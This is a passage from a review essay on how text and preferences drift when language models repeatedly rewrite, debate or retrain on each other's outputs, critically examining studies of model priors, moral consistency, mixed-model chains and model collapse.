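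The wording of the bet may be part of the problem. In this test, the model bet that one number was "more plausible" than another under a known bell curve. The curve determines which number is more plausible, so a model that identifies that number correctly should accept any price below $100 for a bet on it, and its chain would then climb to the peak of the curve. In a later experiment, the prompt said that one option was real and the other fake, which makes the outcome of the bet uncertain.

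### What four image models expect to see

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, applied paired choice to pictures. They used an image generator with ten sliders, each changing one feature, such as smiling or eyeglasses. At each step, a model saw the current image and one with a single slider moved, and chose which better matched a word such as "trustworthy". Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B) each ran ten chains of 2,000 choices for each of 23 words.

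On average across the models, the eyeglasses slider ended highest for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and the smiling slider ended highest for "fun" and "trustworthy". More worryingly, all four models moved a slider that the researchers' software labelled "East Asian" below its midpoint for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking".

Cherep and colleagues then measured the same preferences more directly by moving one slider at a time and having the models either rate each image from 1 to 10 or choose between two images. Both methods gave flatter distributions than the chains. The disagreement was larger for words where the sliders interacted in the chains (a rank correlation of 0.63). This makes sense because moving one slider at a time can't detect a preference for a combination of features.

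These comparisons don't establish that the chains found hidden priors that direct questions miss. If the researchers weighted images in proportion to their ratings, an image rated 8 would count only twice as much as one rated 4, which flattens the distribution whatever the model prefers. The formula fitted to the direct choices assumes that each slider's appeal rises or falls steadily, so it can't represent a preference for a moderate smile.

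Some of the chains also converged poorly. R-hat, a standard check, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values near 1 mean that the chains agree, and researchers often require 1.1 or less. For words about art, such as "beautiful" and "cheap", the median R-hat was 1.03 for Claude and 1.06 for GPT-5.4, but 1.56 for Gemini and 1.60 for Qwen. For faces, 90% of Gemini's values were above 1.1.

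Gemini also had the most extreme endpoints. For "attractive", for example, it moved the "East Asian" slider to 0.16, where 0.5 means no preference. Cherep and colleagues suggest that Gemini and Qwen may have more decisive priors, which would make them reject most proposed images. But Harrison and colleagues' result implies that less noisy choices would have the same effect. Showing a model the same pair of images many times would at least reveal how noisy its choices are. Until someone does this, the direction of these biases is more trustworthy than their relative size.

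Cherep and colleagues also estimated the preferred slider values from all but one of the chains, then used them to predict which images the model would accept in the remaining chain. This is a sensible test of whether the chains agree, but it predicts the same kind of decisions that produced the estimate. A harder test would be to predict which of two job applicants' photographs the model rates as more trustworthy in an ordinary screening prompt.

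### Do stated beliefs match decisions?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. Their study, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), used four medical diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

The main test is whether the stated probability includes everything the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses only some of them with it. If 30% sums up what the model has inferred, the patients it diagnoses should have the disease no more often than the rest. If they have it more often, the model's decision used information that the stated probability left out.

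All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To see how much was missing, Yamin and colleagues measured how far knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition. They also checked whether the stated probabilities changed when the prompt announced that it would score them by squared error:

| Model | Error reduction from knowing the decision | Standard deviation across repeats | Typical difference between prompts |
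|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.097 | 0.218 |

Two independent answers typically differ by about 1.4 times their standard deviation. For Llama 4 Scout that is about 0.14, so a difference of 0.218 means the new wording changed its answers. The other three models show no sign of this.

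GPT-5 with high reasoning gave the most similar answers to the two prompts but still failed the main test on all four tasks, so agreement between two wordings of a question is not enough to validate a stated belief.

The failures may partly reflect noise. If a model's reports vary by nine percentage points between repeats, a single report misses some information that a separate decision can provide, even if both come from the same belief. Averaging many reports for each patient before running the test would show how much of the gap remains.

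Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's overall chance of illness should equal the average of the chances the model gives for each possible value of an unknown detail, weighted by how likely each value is. The models typically violated this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here. The same sort of incoherence makes a Gibbs chain depend on its update order.

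### Moral preferences

The studies of moral preferences show much more concretely how there might be no single prior. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,079 dilemmas written by GPT-4o. Each dilemma had six possible actions, one for each of six values: care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity (keeping things pure or sacred). The models considered one, two, three or six actions at a time, with randomly chosen rewordings and the options in random order.

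| GPT-4o's choices | Care | Fairness | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the action when it is the only one offered | 91% | 68% | 83% |
| Picks the action from all six | 29% | 33% | 7% |

The two figures for sanctity are consistent, because an action can be acceptable without being the best of six. But sanctity ranks ahead of fairness in the first row and far behind it in the second.

Offering the models only two actions at a time gives yet another ranking. GPT-4o picked fairness slightly more often than care from the full set of six actions, but chose care over fairness 60% of the time when those were the only options. Claude 3 showed a similar switch, picking fairness 36% of the time and care 26% from the full set, but care over fairness 53% of the time in pairs. A model with a fixed ranking within each dilemma could produce this pattern if some other action often beat care in the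 dilemmas where care beat fairness, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models are incoherent. But a chain built from paired choices could end up favouring care while one that offers all six actions ends up favouring fairness.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test on newer models. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement ordered from least to most desirable. The models chose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements. If a model prefers one version to an unrelated statement, it should also prefer every more desirable version to that statement.

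Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons kept the right order throughout. Models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly, but their choices often didn't follow that ranking when they compared the versions with something else. Turning on reasoning improved consistency for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, raising the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%. With reasoning on, average consistency was 89% for statements about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom.

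The 59.5% score makes the models seem more erratic than they are. A ladder has six steps, so an 8% chance of a reversal at each would produce that figure. Indifference also raises the score, because a model that always prefers the unrelated statement never reverses its order. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score (80.1%), but its choices changed little from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

#### A stable endpoint without a ranking

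A chain can completely hide inconsistent preferences. Suppose a model prefers moral position A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time, and every step offers it one of the other two positions at random. The chain has a stable endpoint even though the model has no consistent ranking, and it spends a third of its time at each position, exactly as it would if the model had no preference.

This chain moves from B to A four times as often as from A to B. If the model's choices followed a single prior, both moves would be equally common once the chain had settled, as they are for the sampling learners in Griffiths and Kalish's proof. Researchers can therefore compare these counts in any settled chain whose texts fall into three or more groups. Unequal counts rule out a prior of the kind in the proof, but equal counts don't establish one.

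#### Can the distribution be stable if the answers vary?

A defender of chains could reply that varied answers are not evidence against a prior. The theorem applies to learners that sample their answers, so the answers have to vary, and only their proportions need to be stable.

Ajayi and colleagues provide some support for this. They fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the ladder positions were shuffled. The choices were therefore quite predictable despite the reversals. However, the test used temperature 0, so it provides little evidence about how a model's answers vary under ordinary sampling, and it only predicted choices in the same format.

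The reply rebuts the complaint that a model gives different answers to the same question, but it fails when the proportions themselves change with the format, as they did in Jotautaitė and colleagues' dilemmas. A researcher can still say that GPT-4o tends to favour care over fairness in paired choices, but calling that tendency "GPT-4o's moral prior" would claim too much.

To tell a change in the model's preference from chance variation, a researcher has to ask each question many times in each format. With 100 independent answers per format, two proportions near one half have to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A handful of answers to each version of a moral question are too few to show whether the model's preference has changed.

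## Chains that pass through different models and people

A news story may go through one company's summarizer, another company's translator and a human editor before anybody reads it. Most of the chains described so far used one model and one fixed instruction, which leaves out several things that happen to text in circulation:

- Text passes through other models, which may pull it somewhere else. The result then depends on how hard each model pulls as well as on where each would end up alone.
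- Instructions vary. A request to "make this friendlier" can undo the drift from ten summaries or add to it.
- People edit. They can bring in material that a model wouldn't have written, which should slow convergence, unless they mostly accept what the model gives them.
- People choose what to pass on. If they share cheerful versions 20% more often than gloomy ones, ten rounds of sharing turn an even split into 86% cheerful, even if nobody changes a word. The opposite preference could cancel out a model's pull.
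- Writers combine sources, so a detail missing from one version may survive in another. About a third of the details in Ghafouri and Ferrara's library story survived 100 steps. Three versions that had lost details independently would contain about 71% between them, but the real gain would be smaller because the same kinds of detail tend to disappear every time.
- Some writers go back to the original. Suppose each rewrite covers 10% of the remaining distance to an endpoint, and one writer in five works from the original instead of the latest version. On average, the text then settles only 36% of the way there.

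### Learners with different priors

Griffiths and Kalish's proof assumes that all learners share one prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) showed in *When extremists win* that when learners have different priors, the chain often doesn't end at the average of those priors.

In the first simulation, each learner heard ten sentences in an artificial language, estimated how often a grammatical rule applied, and produced ten sentences for the next learner. Half the learners had a weak prior, Beta(2,1), and expected the rule to apply 67% of the time. The other half had a strong prior, Beta(1,10), and expected 9%. The mixed chain settled at 27%, below the 38% average of the two expectations.

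We can work out where the 27% comes from. A learner that samples with a Beta(a,b) prior and hears n sentences moves the expected proportion part of the way to its own prior. The fraction of the distance it covers is:

w = (a + b) / (a + b + n)

This is 3/13, or 23%, for the weak learners and 11/21, or 52%, for the strong ones. The chain's average settles where these pulls balance, which is the average of the priors weighted by w:

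(0.23 × 0.67 + 0.52 × 0.09) / (0.23 + 0.52) = 0.27

In the mixed chain, the rate at which weak learners followed the rule fell from 67% to 36%, while the rate for strong learners rose only from 9% to 17.5%. So even the answers from one type of learner no longer reveal that type's prior.

A small minority can strongly affect the whole population. When 95% of learners had a flat prior and 5% had a Beta(100,1) prior in favour of the rule, the population followed it almost 80% of the time. By the formula above, that figure fits learners who pass on about 100 sentences, whereas ten sentences would give 61%. Hearing more data weakens every learner's pull, but much more so for learners with a flat prior. When learners picked the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, the same 5% led to almost complete adoption of the rule by step 100.

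Extreme learners don't always shift the average. Navarro and colleagues also gave every learner its own prior and tested six combinations of how opinions were spread and which learners were most confident. The average moved noticeably in only one combination, where the most extreme learners were also the most confident and there were no equally extreme learners on the other side. The answers became less varied in all six.

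Navarro and colleagues then tested the idea on people, asking 320 Americans and Australians who would be prime minister after Australia's 2016 election. Each participant first received a tip from a fictional friend who followed politics but had been drinking. The four options included two retired politicians, one of them British. Most Americans followed the tip, while Australians tended to choose Malcolm Turnbull whatever the tip was. The researchers built chains from these answers by using each answer as the tip for the next person. Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up 10–20% of the chain.

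The all-American chain settled on Gordon Brown, the retired British prime minister, 42% of the time, although a separate group of Americans had given him only a 23% chance when asked directly. Americans may have been too varied a group to share a single prior, and the same could be true of several models in a chain.

### The same arithmetic for rewriting

Suppose each step of a chain uses one of two models, chosen at random. Model A moves the text's hopefulness score 10% of the way toward 8, and model B moves it 50% of the way toward 2.

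| Share of steps by model B | Where the chain settles | Average of 8 and 2, weighted by share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

After 50 steps on its own, each model would be almost at its endpoint, and the two endpoints would look equally stable. The difference in pull shows up only in the early steps, so readers can't predict how a mixed chain would behave from a study that reports only final texts. The result also depends on which model goes last. In the half-and-half chain, texts that model A has just written average 3.5, and those from model B average 2.5.

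In this example the mixed endpoint has to lie between 2 and 8, but with real text it can fall outside the range of the two models' own endpoints. Suppose model A turns lists into outlines and outlines into essays, and leaves essays alone, while model B turns essays into outlines and outlines into lists, and leaves lists alone. A chain that uses only A ends with essays, and one that uses only B ends with lists. If each step instead uses A or B with equal probability, the chain in the long run produces each format a third of the time. If essays score 0.6 for positivity, lists 0.4 and outlines 0, the mixed chain averages 0.33, which is below both models' endpoints.

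### What happened when researchers mixed models

Perez and colleagues ran a side experiment in which two models shared a chain. The mixed chain's endpoint seems to have fallen often, but not always, between the endpoints of chains that used each model alone. They left mixed populations with varied instructions to future work.

In the mixed translation chains from Mohamed and colleagues, the software picked Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B at random for each direction of each round trip. The table compares the average gradient of factual accuracy for these chains with the single-model figures (more negative means faster loss).

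| Bridge language | Llama alone | Mistral alone | Both, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.007 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 | −0.035 |

By these figures, the mixed French chain was level with Mistral alone, although Mohamed and colleagues describe it as slightly worse than either model alone. In both languages, the mixed chain did worse than the average of the two models.

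We'd expect this if lost facts rarely come back, since even a careful translator can't restore what the previous one dropped. Mistral also took part in three quarters of the round trips, because Llama handled both directions in only a quarter of them. The less reliable model may therefore affect factual accuracy more than its share of the work suggests. Tone should depend more on whichever model shifts it more strongly, because a later model can reverse an earlier change.

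They also tried longer routes on the same 150 news articles:

| Models | Bridge languages | Accuracy after 10 rounds | Accuracy after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Mistral | French, Thai | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 9B | French, Thai | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| Llama, Mistral | French, Thai, Chinese, German | 0.054 | 0.04 |

Mohamed and colleagues conclude that adding languages speeds up distortion, and suggest that Gemma helped because it is a larger model. But the differences are small, and nearly all the facts were lost by round 10 in every version. A round with four bridge languages also contains five translations instead of three, so by round 10 the text in the last row had been translated 50 times and the text in the others 30 times. Comparing the chains after the same number of translations would be fairer.

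Gemma had a different effect when the task was rephrasing. On 30 news articles, a chain of Llama and Mistral lost wording and facts faster than either model alone, and adding Gemma sped up the loss further. This may be because models tend to edit their own text less than text from another model. If so, a mixed chain would not settle into one model's style, and each change of wording could lose another fact.

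### Common training or common task?

When different models converge on the same result, the cause could be their overlapping training text, which sometimes includes the output of other companies' models. It could also be the task, which may allow few results.

The paraphrase cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched models at random. The task allows a model to return to an earlier wording, but that doesn't explain why a second model would choose the same wording the first used two steps earlier. For that to happen, the models must favour the same phrases, so the mixed chain is better evidence of common training than two separate chains that each cycle. The evidence is weaker if the software also passed on the most probable of several candidates, because that favours common phrases whichever model wrote them.

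Three comparisons would help to separate the explanations:

- Give people the same task. If their texts end up in the same place, the models' training isn't needed to explain it (though the models may have learned the habit from people).
- Change the task while keeping the models. An endpoint that comes from common training should survive a change from summarizing to continuing, for example.
- Include a model with a different history, such as one trained only on text from before chatbots. Models from different companies are a weaker test, because their training data overlap.

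### Seven models in debate

In the largest recent experiment with mixed models, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The seven models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each model also debated a copy of itself, as a baseline for where it would end up without a different partner.

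Ko and Geiping turned every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for the topic, leaving mostly style and approach. Conversations between copies of the same model began in the same region for all models, then moved toward a different region for each model. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant". Repeated runs of selected models returned to similar regions.

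One of Ko and Geiping's main statistics is weaker evidence of separation than it appears. For each model, they took the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat a score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups always equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight reported scores (one is for Claude Opus 4.5, which only talked to itself) are below 2. The graphs and the repeated runs are better evidence that the regions differ.

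#### Unequal influence

When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than the endpoints each reached when debating copies of itself. The results ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly further apart for Grok and Gemini.

Ko and Geiping also measured each model's "pull" toward its partner. A pull of 0 means that the model ended where it does when paired with a copy of itself, and 1 means that it ended at its partner's usual endpoint. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull (0.27) and GPT-4.1 nano the highest (0.67). They describe Claude as a strong attractor and GPT-4.1 nano as especially malleable. However, GPT-4.1 nano appears in only one of the 17 pairings, so its score may reflect the influence of its partner, GPT-4o mini, as much as its own malleability.

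Regression to the mean also inflates these figures, because a model whose debate with its copy happened to end far from the partner's region will probably end closer next time anyway. If repeated runs scatter about as widely as the two regions are apart, a model unaffected by its partner would still show a pull of about 0.33. It would also show an apparent sideways drift, away from the line between the two endpoints, of about 0.75 of that line's length. Claude Haiku's figures were 0.27 and 0.73, so its partners may hardly have moved it.

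The pulls of Nemotron (0.59) and Gemini (0.54) are harder to explain by noise, because noise can raise a pull above one half only if the model's endpoints vary more than its partner's. The average reduction in distance is also unlikely to come from noise, which affects the distances before and after in the same way. Running each self-debate twice would show what pull to expect from noise alone.

The influence also showed in the text. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated the replies for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others did (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for Qwen), and its partners began to do so more too. GPT-4o mini, Qwen and a smaller Gemini model made their partners more flattering.

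Opinions followed a different pattern. Gemini, the GPT models and Qwen tended to move toward neutral whether they started out supporting or opposing a statement, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. A GPT model assigned to oppose a statement sometimes ended up supporting it. Two models can therefore develop a similar style while still expressing different opinions, so similar style isn't evidence of similar values.

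#### Why a conversation is not a chain

In a debate, unlike in a transmission chain, each participant sees the topic and all earlier replies. The next reply depends on that whole history, so the theory of endpoint distributions doesn't apply to the latest reply alone.

The partners also have different tasks. A model that answers a comment about the conversation will naturally talk about the conversation. Its partner has influenced it, but it wouldn't necessarily rewrite a newspaper article in its partner's style. A researcher could test this by running the same pairs in a rewriting chain and checking whether Claude Haiku still dominates. The debates are good evidence that influence between models can be unequal, but they don't provide the values of w for a rewriting chain.

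### Readers at the end of the chain

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each of five studies. They compared people who read the original texts with people who read versions that had gone through all 100 transmission steps and the final rewrite for a human reader.

| What readers judged | Original | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly about the library story | 81% | 42% |
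| Credibility of a hedged text on sweeteners (1–7) | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Credibility of an assertive text on sweeteners (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Whether a text on a campus speaker treated both sides fairly (1–7) | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Support for hosting the speaker (1–7) | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Whether an intensely emotional post felt genuine (1–7) | 6.02 | 4.74 |

The drop in correct answers mostly reflects which details remained in the text. Readers of the transmitted story did well on the project's cost (78%) and the level of public support (88%), but almost nobody could give the number of new jobs or name the councilman who voted against the project. More worryingly, readers found the sweetener texts more credible after transmission. The difference in support for the speaker was too small to distinguish from chance, so a large change in how balanced a text seems doesn't necessarily change readers' minds.

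It's hard to tell how much of this the 100 steps caused, because the last instruction was different and could have a large effect of its own. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran another set of chains on posts about a career change, each written to express one emotion. A model then judged which emotion each text expressed:

| Original emotion | Still recognisable after 100 steps | After the rewrite for a human reader |
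|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Changing the instruction once, to mention a human reader, affected anxiety far more than the previous 100 steps had, and more than half of the anxious posts became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader leads the model to be helpful, and that it treats being helpful as being positive. Someone who had studied only the 100-step chain would have wrongly predicted that anxious posts would still be anxious when they reached people.

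The missing control is the original text rewritten once for a human reader. If readers found that version just as credible, the gain would come from the final rewrite rather than the chain.

The readers' answers also give some evidence about selection. They were more willing to share the transmitted version than the original for both the hedged sweetener text (4.20 against 3.19) and the assertive one (3.65 against 3.10). If people act on such answers, their choices would reinforce the model's tendency toward moderate confidence. They were equally willing to share both versions of the intensely emotional post. This evidence covers only what the readers said they would do, since they never passed anything on.

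### People in the middle

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, included people in the chain. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People handled all the stages, none of them, or just one type, and GPT-4 Turbo handled the rest at temperature 0.5. The model was already old when the study appeared. In all, 333 people helped produce 427 story versions, and other participants rated the stories' creativity.

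The all-AI stories were rated higher than the all-human ones (5.10 versus 4.35 out of 7) but were much more similar to one another. Li and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between a story's embedding and those of other stories written from the same prompt under the same conditions.

| Stages done by people | Diversity | Change from draft to final version |
|---|---|---|
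| All | 0.53 | −0.11 |
| Planning | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Drafting | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 | Small rise |
| Both revisions | 0.40 | +0.23 |
| None | 0.19 | +0.02 |

(The figures for "all" and "none" cover every version of the stories, and the others only the final version.)

Two rounds of AI revision removed nearly half of the variety that human drafts added above the all-AI level of 0.19, but only about a fifth of the variety that human plans added. A plan sets the story's characters and events, which the model mostly kept while changing the wording. Reviews had little effect, apparently because the model did not follow much of the advice.

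Li and colleagues recommend having people do the planning, since this added variety without a clear loss of creativity. That is reasonable for this setup, but the experiment had only 24 planned chains per condition, spread over four prompts. After correction for multiple comparisons, the final creativity ratings did not differ significantly between any of the four mixed arrangements, so they don't show that having people plan is better for creativity than having them revise.

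Human revision may have produced high diversity because people revise more boldly than models. People in the all-human chains dropped or transformed story elements much more often, which gives this some support. But the diversity could also come from the human revisers working last and from there being two of them per story, compared with one planner. Adding a final AI revision after theirs would show how much of the variety remains.

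This means that "human in the loop" covers several different conditions in chain studies. Someone who writes the plan changes where the chain starts, someone who revises at every round becomes part of the transition rule, and a reviewer whose comments the model ignores changes almost nothing.

### From chains to text in circulation

None of the experiments in this section tests a chain's prediction against the history of real documents. Acerbi's comparison of human chains with people's willingness to share comes closer, but it involved no language models and asked people what they would share instead of observing what they shared.

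A direct test would need texts with known sources, such as press releases and the articles based on them, or product descriptions that sellers copy from one another. Researchers would run chains with the models and instructions those writers use, and publish the predicted direction and size of the change before looking at the documents. They would also need similar texts that people rewrote without AI, because journalists cut hedges and percentages from press releases long before chatbots existed.

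The prediction would have to cover both how models rewrite the text and which versions people select. If surviving versions are more positive than the original, the models may have made them more positive, or readers may have shared the positive ones more often. Comparing each version with the one it was based on measures the rewriting, and counting how often others reuse each version measures the selection.

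Most real chains are probably short. If a press release goes through two or three rewrites before readers see it, the first three steps of an experimental chain are the relevant ones for predicting the result, and the endpoint may never matter.

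## Chains in which outputs become training data

A model's output can also reach another model through training. A developer may train a new model on web pages that an older model wrote, or deliberately use its current model to generate training data. Researchers imitate this with a retraining chain, in which each model writes a large collection of texts and the next model trains on it before writing its own.

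In these chains, every step changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which stayed the same in the chains described so far. The next model also learns from all the texts at once, whereas earlier each text was passed on separately, and a phrase survives only if it appears often enough in a finite sample. "Prior" now refers to what the training procedure favours. The starting weights, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data all affect the resulting model.

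Some researchers restart from the same base model at every step, so information passes only through the text. Others continue training from the previous step's weights, which may retain information that has disappeared from the latest texts. The first method more closely matches Griffiths and Kalish's proof, in which all learners share one prior.

### When a fixed-model chain predicts retraining

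Take the toy model whose rewriting chains end with three quarters of the texts hedged, whatever the starting text.

Suppose the same model trains on a collection in which half the texts are hedged, learns it perfectly, and writes new texts from scratch at temperature 1. About half the texts in the new collection will be hedged too, and so on in the next. The model's rewriting tendency has no effect, because it isn't rewriting anything. If a model rewrites the whole collection before each round of training, the tendency acts at every step, and the fixed-model chain becomes a reasonable guide.

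The prediction also requires that every step use the same sampling settings and starting weights, and that training on a text affect the model's outputs in the same way as including it in a prompt. The last requirement is a substantial assumption because training and prompting involve different kinds of learning.

### The argument for amplification

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that repeated learning amplifies whatever bias the prior contains. Their learners are Bayesian and share a prior, but each picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling one. After enough steps, the chain settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If a filter rules out some hypotheses along the way, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

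The proof treats each step as a round of expectation-maximization, a standard method that improves an estimate by alternating between two calculations. It assumes that each learner sees enough data to represent its predecessor's hypothesis well. But that much data can also keep the chain on one hypothesis. Suppose the prior makes hypothesis A ten times as probable as B, and each example from a B speaker typically favours B by a factor of 1.1. After 25 typical examples, the evidence favours B by a factor of 10.8, just enough to outweigh the prior, so the next learner picks B too. With a thousand examples, the chain would practically never leave B. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that too much data slows the chain. So in practice, amplification depends on the sample size as well as the prior.

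Their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and most kept the weights fixed:

- GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B inferred which objects switch on a light, then generated examples for the next step. The models' beliefs narrowed toward one rule. When the prompt included an irrelevant sentence about turning off a screen, the chains tended to settle on rules in which the screen was off.
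- In another task, models invented acronyms. With 4 to 10 common words among the 20 starting acronyms, over 92% were common words by the end. With only 2, the figure was 44%. A good acronym usually spells a word, so the task may have requested part of this.
- Llama-2-7B was the only model they retrained. At each step, another model ranked its answers by helpfulness, and it learned to prefer the top-ranked ones. Its answers grew longer, but much less so when the ranking model's prompt asked for concise answers.

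The last result suggests that the ranking model's preferences drove much of the growth, so the growth is weak evidence of a prior in Llama. Because the fixed-weight and retraining experiments used different tasks, they can't show whether results from one kind of chain predict results from the other. Running both kinds of chain on one model with the same starting data would test this directly.

#### Planted traits usually persist or fade

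A broader test on newer models found little amplification. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained models to show traits such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, then trained successive models on the outputs. In most of these chains, each step restarted from the original model. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew by at least 15 points out of 100 in only 12 of 270 runs. Amplification was also fragile. In one chat experiment, the trait grew with 24 starting examples but decayed with 26.

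This contradicts the theory less than it might seem, because the researchers planted the trait in the starting data and the original model didn't have it to the same degree. If the chain moves toward the original model's prior, the trait should fade, and it should fade more slowly when each step passes on more data. With 250 or 1,000 examples per step, it stayed roughly constant. To test for amplification, researchers would have to track a tendency that the original model already had.

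Direct preference optimization trains a model to favour one answer over another. Under this method, traits grew reliably when each step inherited the previous step's weights. But the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so the training rewarded moving away from the original. When each step restarted instead of inheriting weights, the growth mostly disappeared.

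### Ten steps with LLaMA-2

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* makes the most ambitious case that a retraining chain reveals a prior. It used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023. At each of ten steps, the model wrote 50,000 continuations of 50-token prompts at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. A fresh copy of the base model was then trained on those continuations. Each condition had five runs.

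The central measure is compositional structure, meaning whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical form. For example, two sentences about giving are similar in both respects if each names the giver first, then the gift, then the recipient. The study predicted that this structure would first rise, as learning made the language more regular, and then fall, because nothing required the text to be useful for communication. Ordinary model collapse, the gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on their own output, should produce only a fall.

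To check that the rise wasn't just the removal of irregularities in human text, the study also started chains from artificial text with completely regular grammar. Other chains kept only 70% of the passages at each step, chosen at random or by a larger model that scored how well they conveyed information.

| LLaMA-2 chains | Start | Step 3 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
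| Regular text, no filter | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, random 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary text, best 70% kept | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The evidence for the fall is convincing, and a separate test of grammatical generalization showed the same pattern. The control provides less convincing evidence about the rise. When chains started from regular text, the rise shrank from 0.06 to 0.02, so the removal of irregularities could explain most of it. The five unfiltered runs from ordinary text ended between 0.29 and 0.33, a wider spread than the remaining rise.

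The study interprets the endpoint as the model's implicit prior, partly because chains started from both kinds of text ended close together. That is good evidence that the starting text was losing its influence, but the chains may not have settled. The share of regular verb forms was still rising by 0.023 per step between steps 7 and 10, compared with 0.025 per step between steps 5 and 7.

LLaMA-2's unprompted text already shows its prior over text, and it should look roughly like the model's training data, not like the impoverished text at step 10. If it does, the endpoint reflects the whole procedure of sampling and retraining rather than the prior alone. Comparing the unprompted text with the text at step 10 would take little compute.

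#### Sample size and temperature

Cutting the sample from 50,000 passages to 5,000 moved the peak in structure from step 3 to step 1 or 2. A prior would produce this shift, since it has more influence when there is less data. But random loss is also faster in small samples, so the result fits both explanations.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moved the peak from step 4 to step 2 and reduced structure at step 10 from 0.37 to 0.24. The study treats a low temperature as another way to limit what passes from one model to the next. But unlike a smaller sample, which adds random error without favouring any form, a low temperature systematically favours common forms. Suppose two phrasings start at 60% and 40%, and every model learns the proportions perfectly. If each step applies a temperature of 0.8, the more common phrasing reaches 98% after ten steps, even though the models have no preference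 beyond the original proportions.

### How much chance alone can remove

Neutral drift provides a baseline for what would happen without any preference. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the chance that a word with frequency p is missing from the next collection of M words as (1 − p)^M. For a word that appears once in 30,000 words, the chance is 37% if the next collection also has 30,000 words. Once a word is gone, a model that only counts words can't bring it back.

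To follow a word over many steps, let q(t) be the chance that all descendants of a single copy have disappeared by step t. Each copy leaves one copy on average in the next collection, so to a close approximation:

q(t+1) = e^(q(t) − 1), with q(0) = 0

A word that starts with k copies has disappeared by step t with probability q(t)^k. We calculated these figures:

| Copies at the start | Missing after 1 step | Missing after 12 steps |
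|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 86% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 48% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 5% |

The average number of copies never changes. Of the words that started with one copy, 14% survive 12 steps, and those average about seven copies. Chance has removed most of the rare words without favouring any particular word.

Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) suggest the same mechanism could explain why rare words in human languages become regular faster, since learners see fewer examples of them. So rare forms disappearing first is not by itself evidence of a preference.

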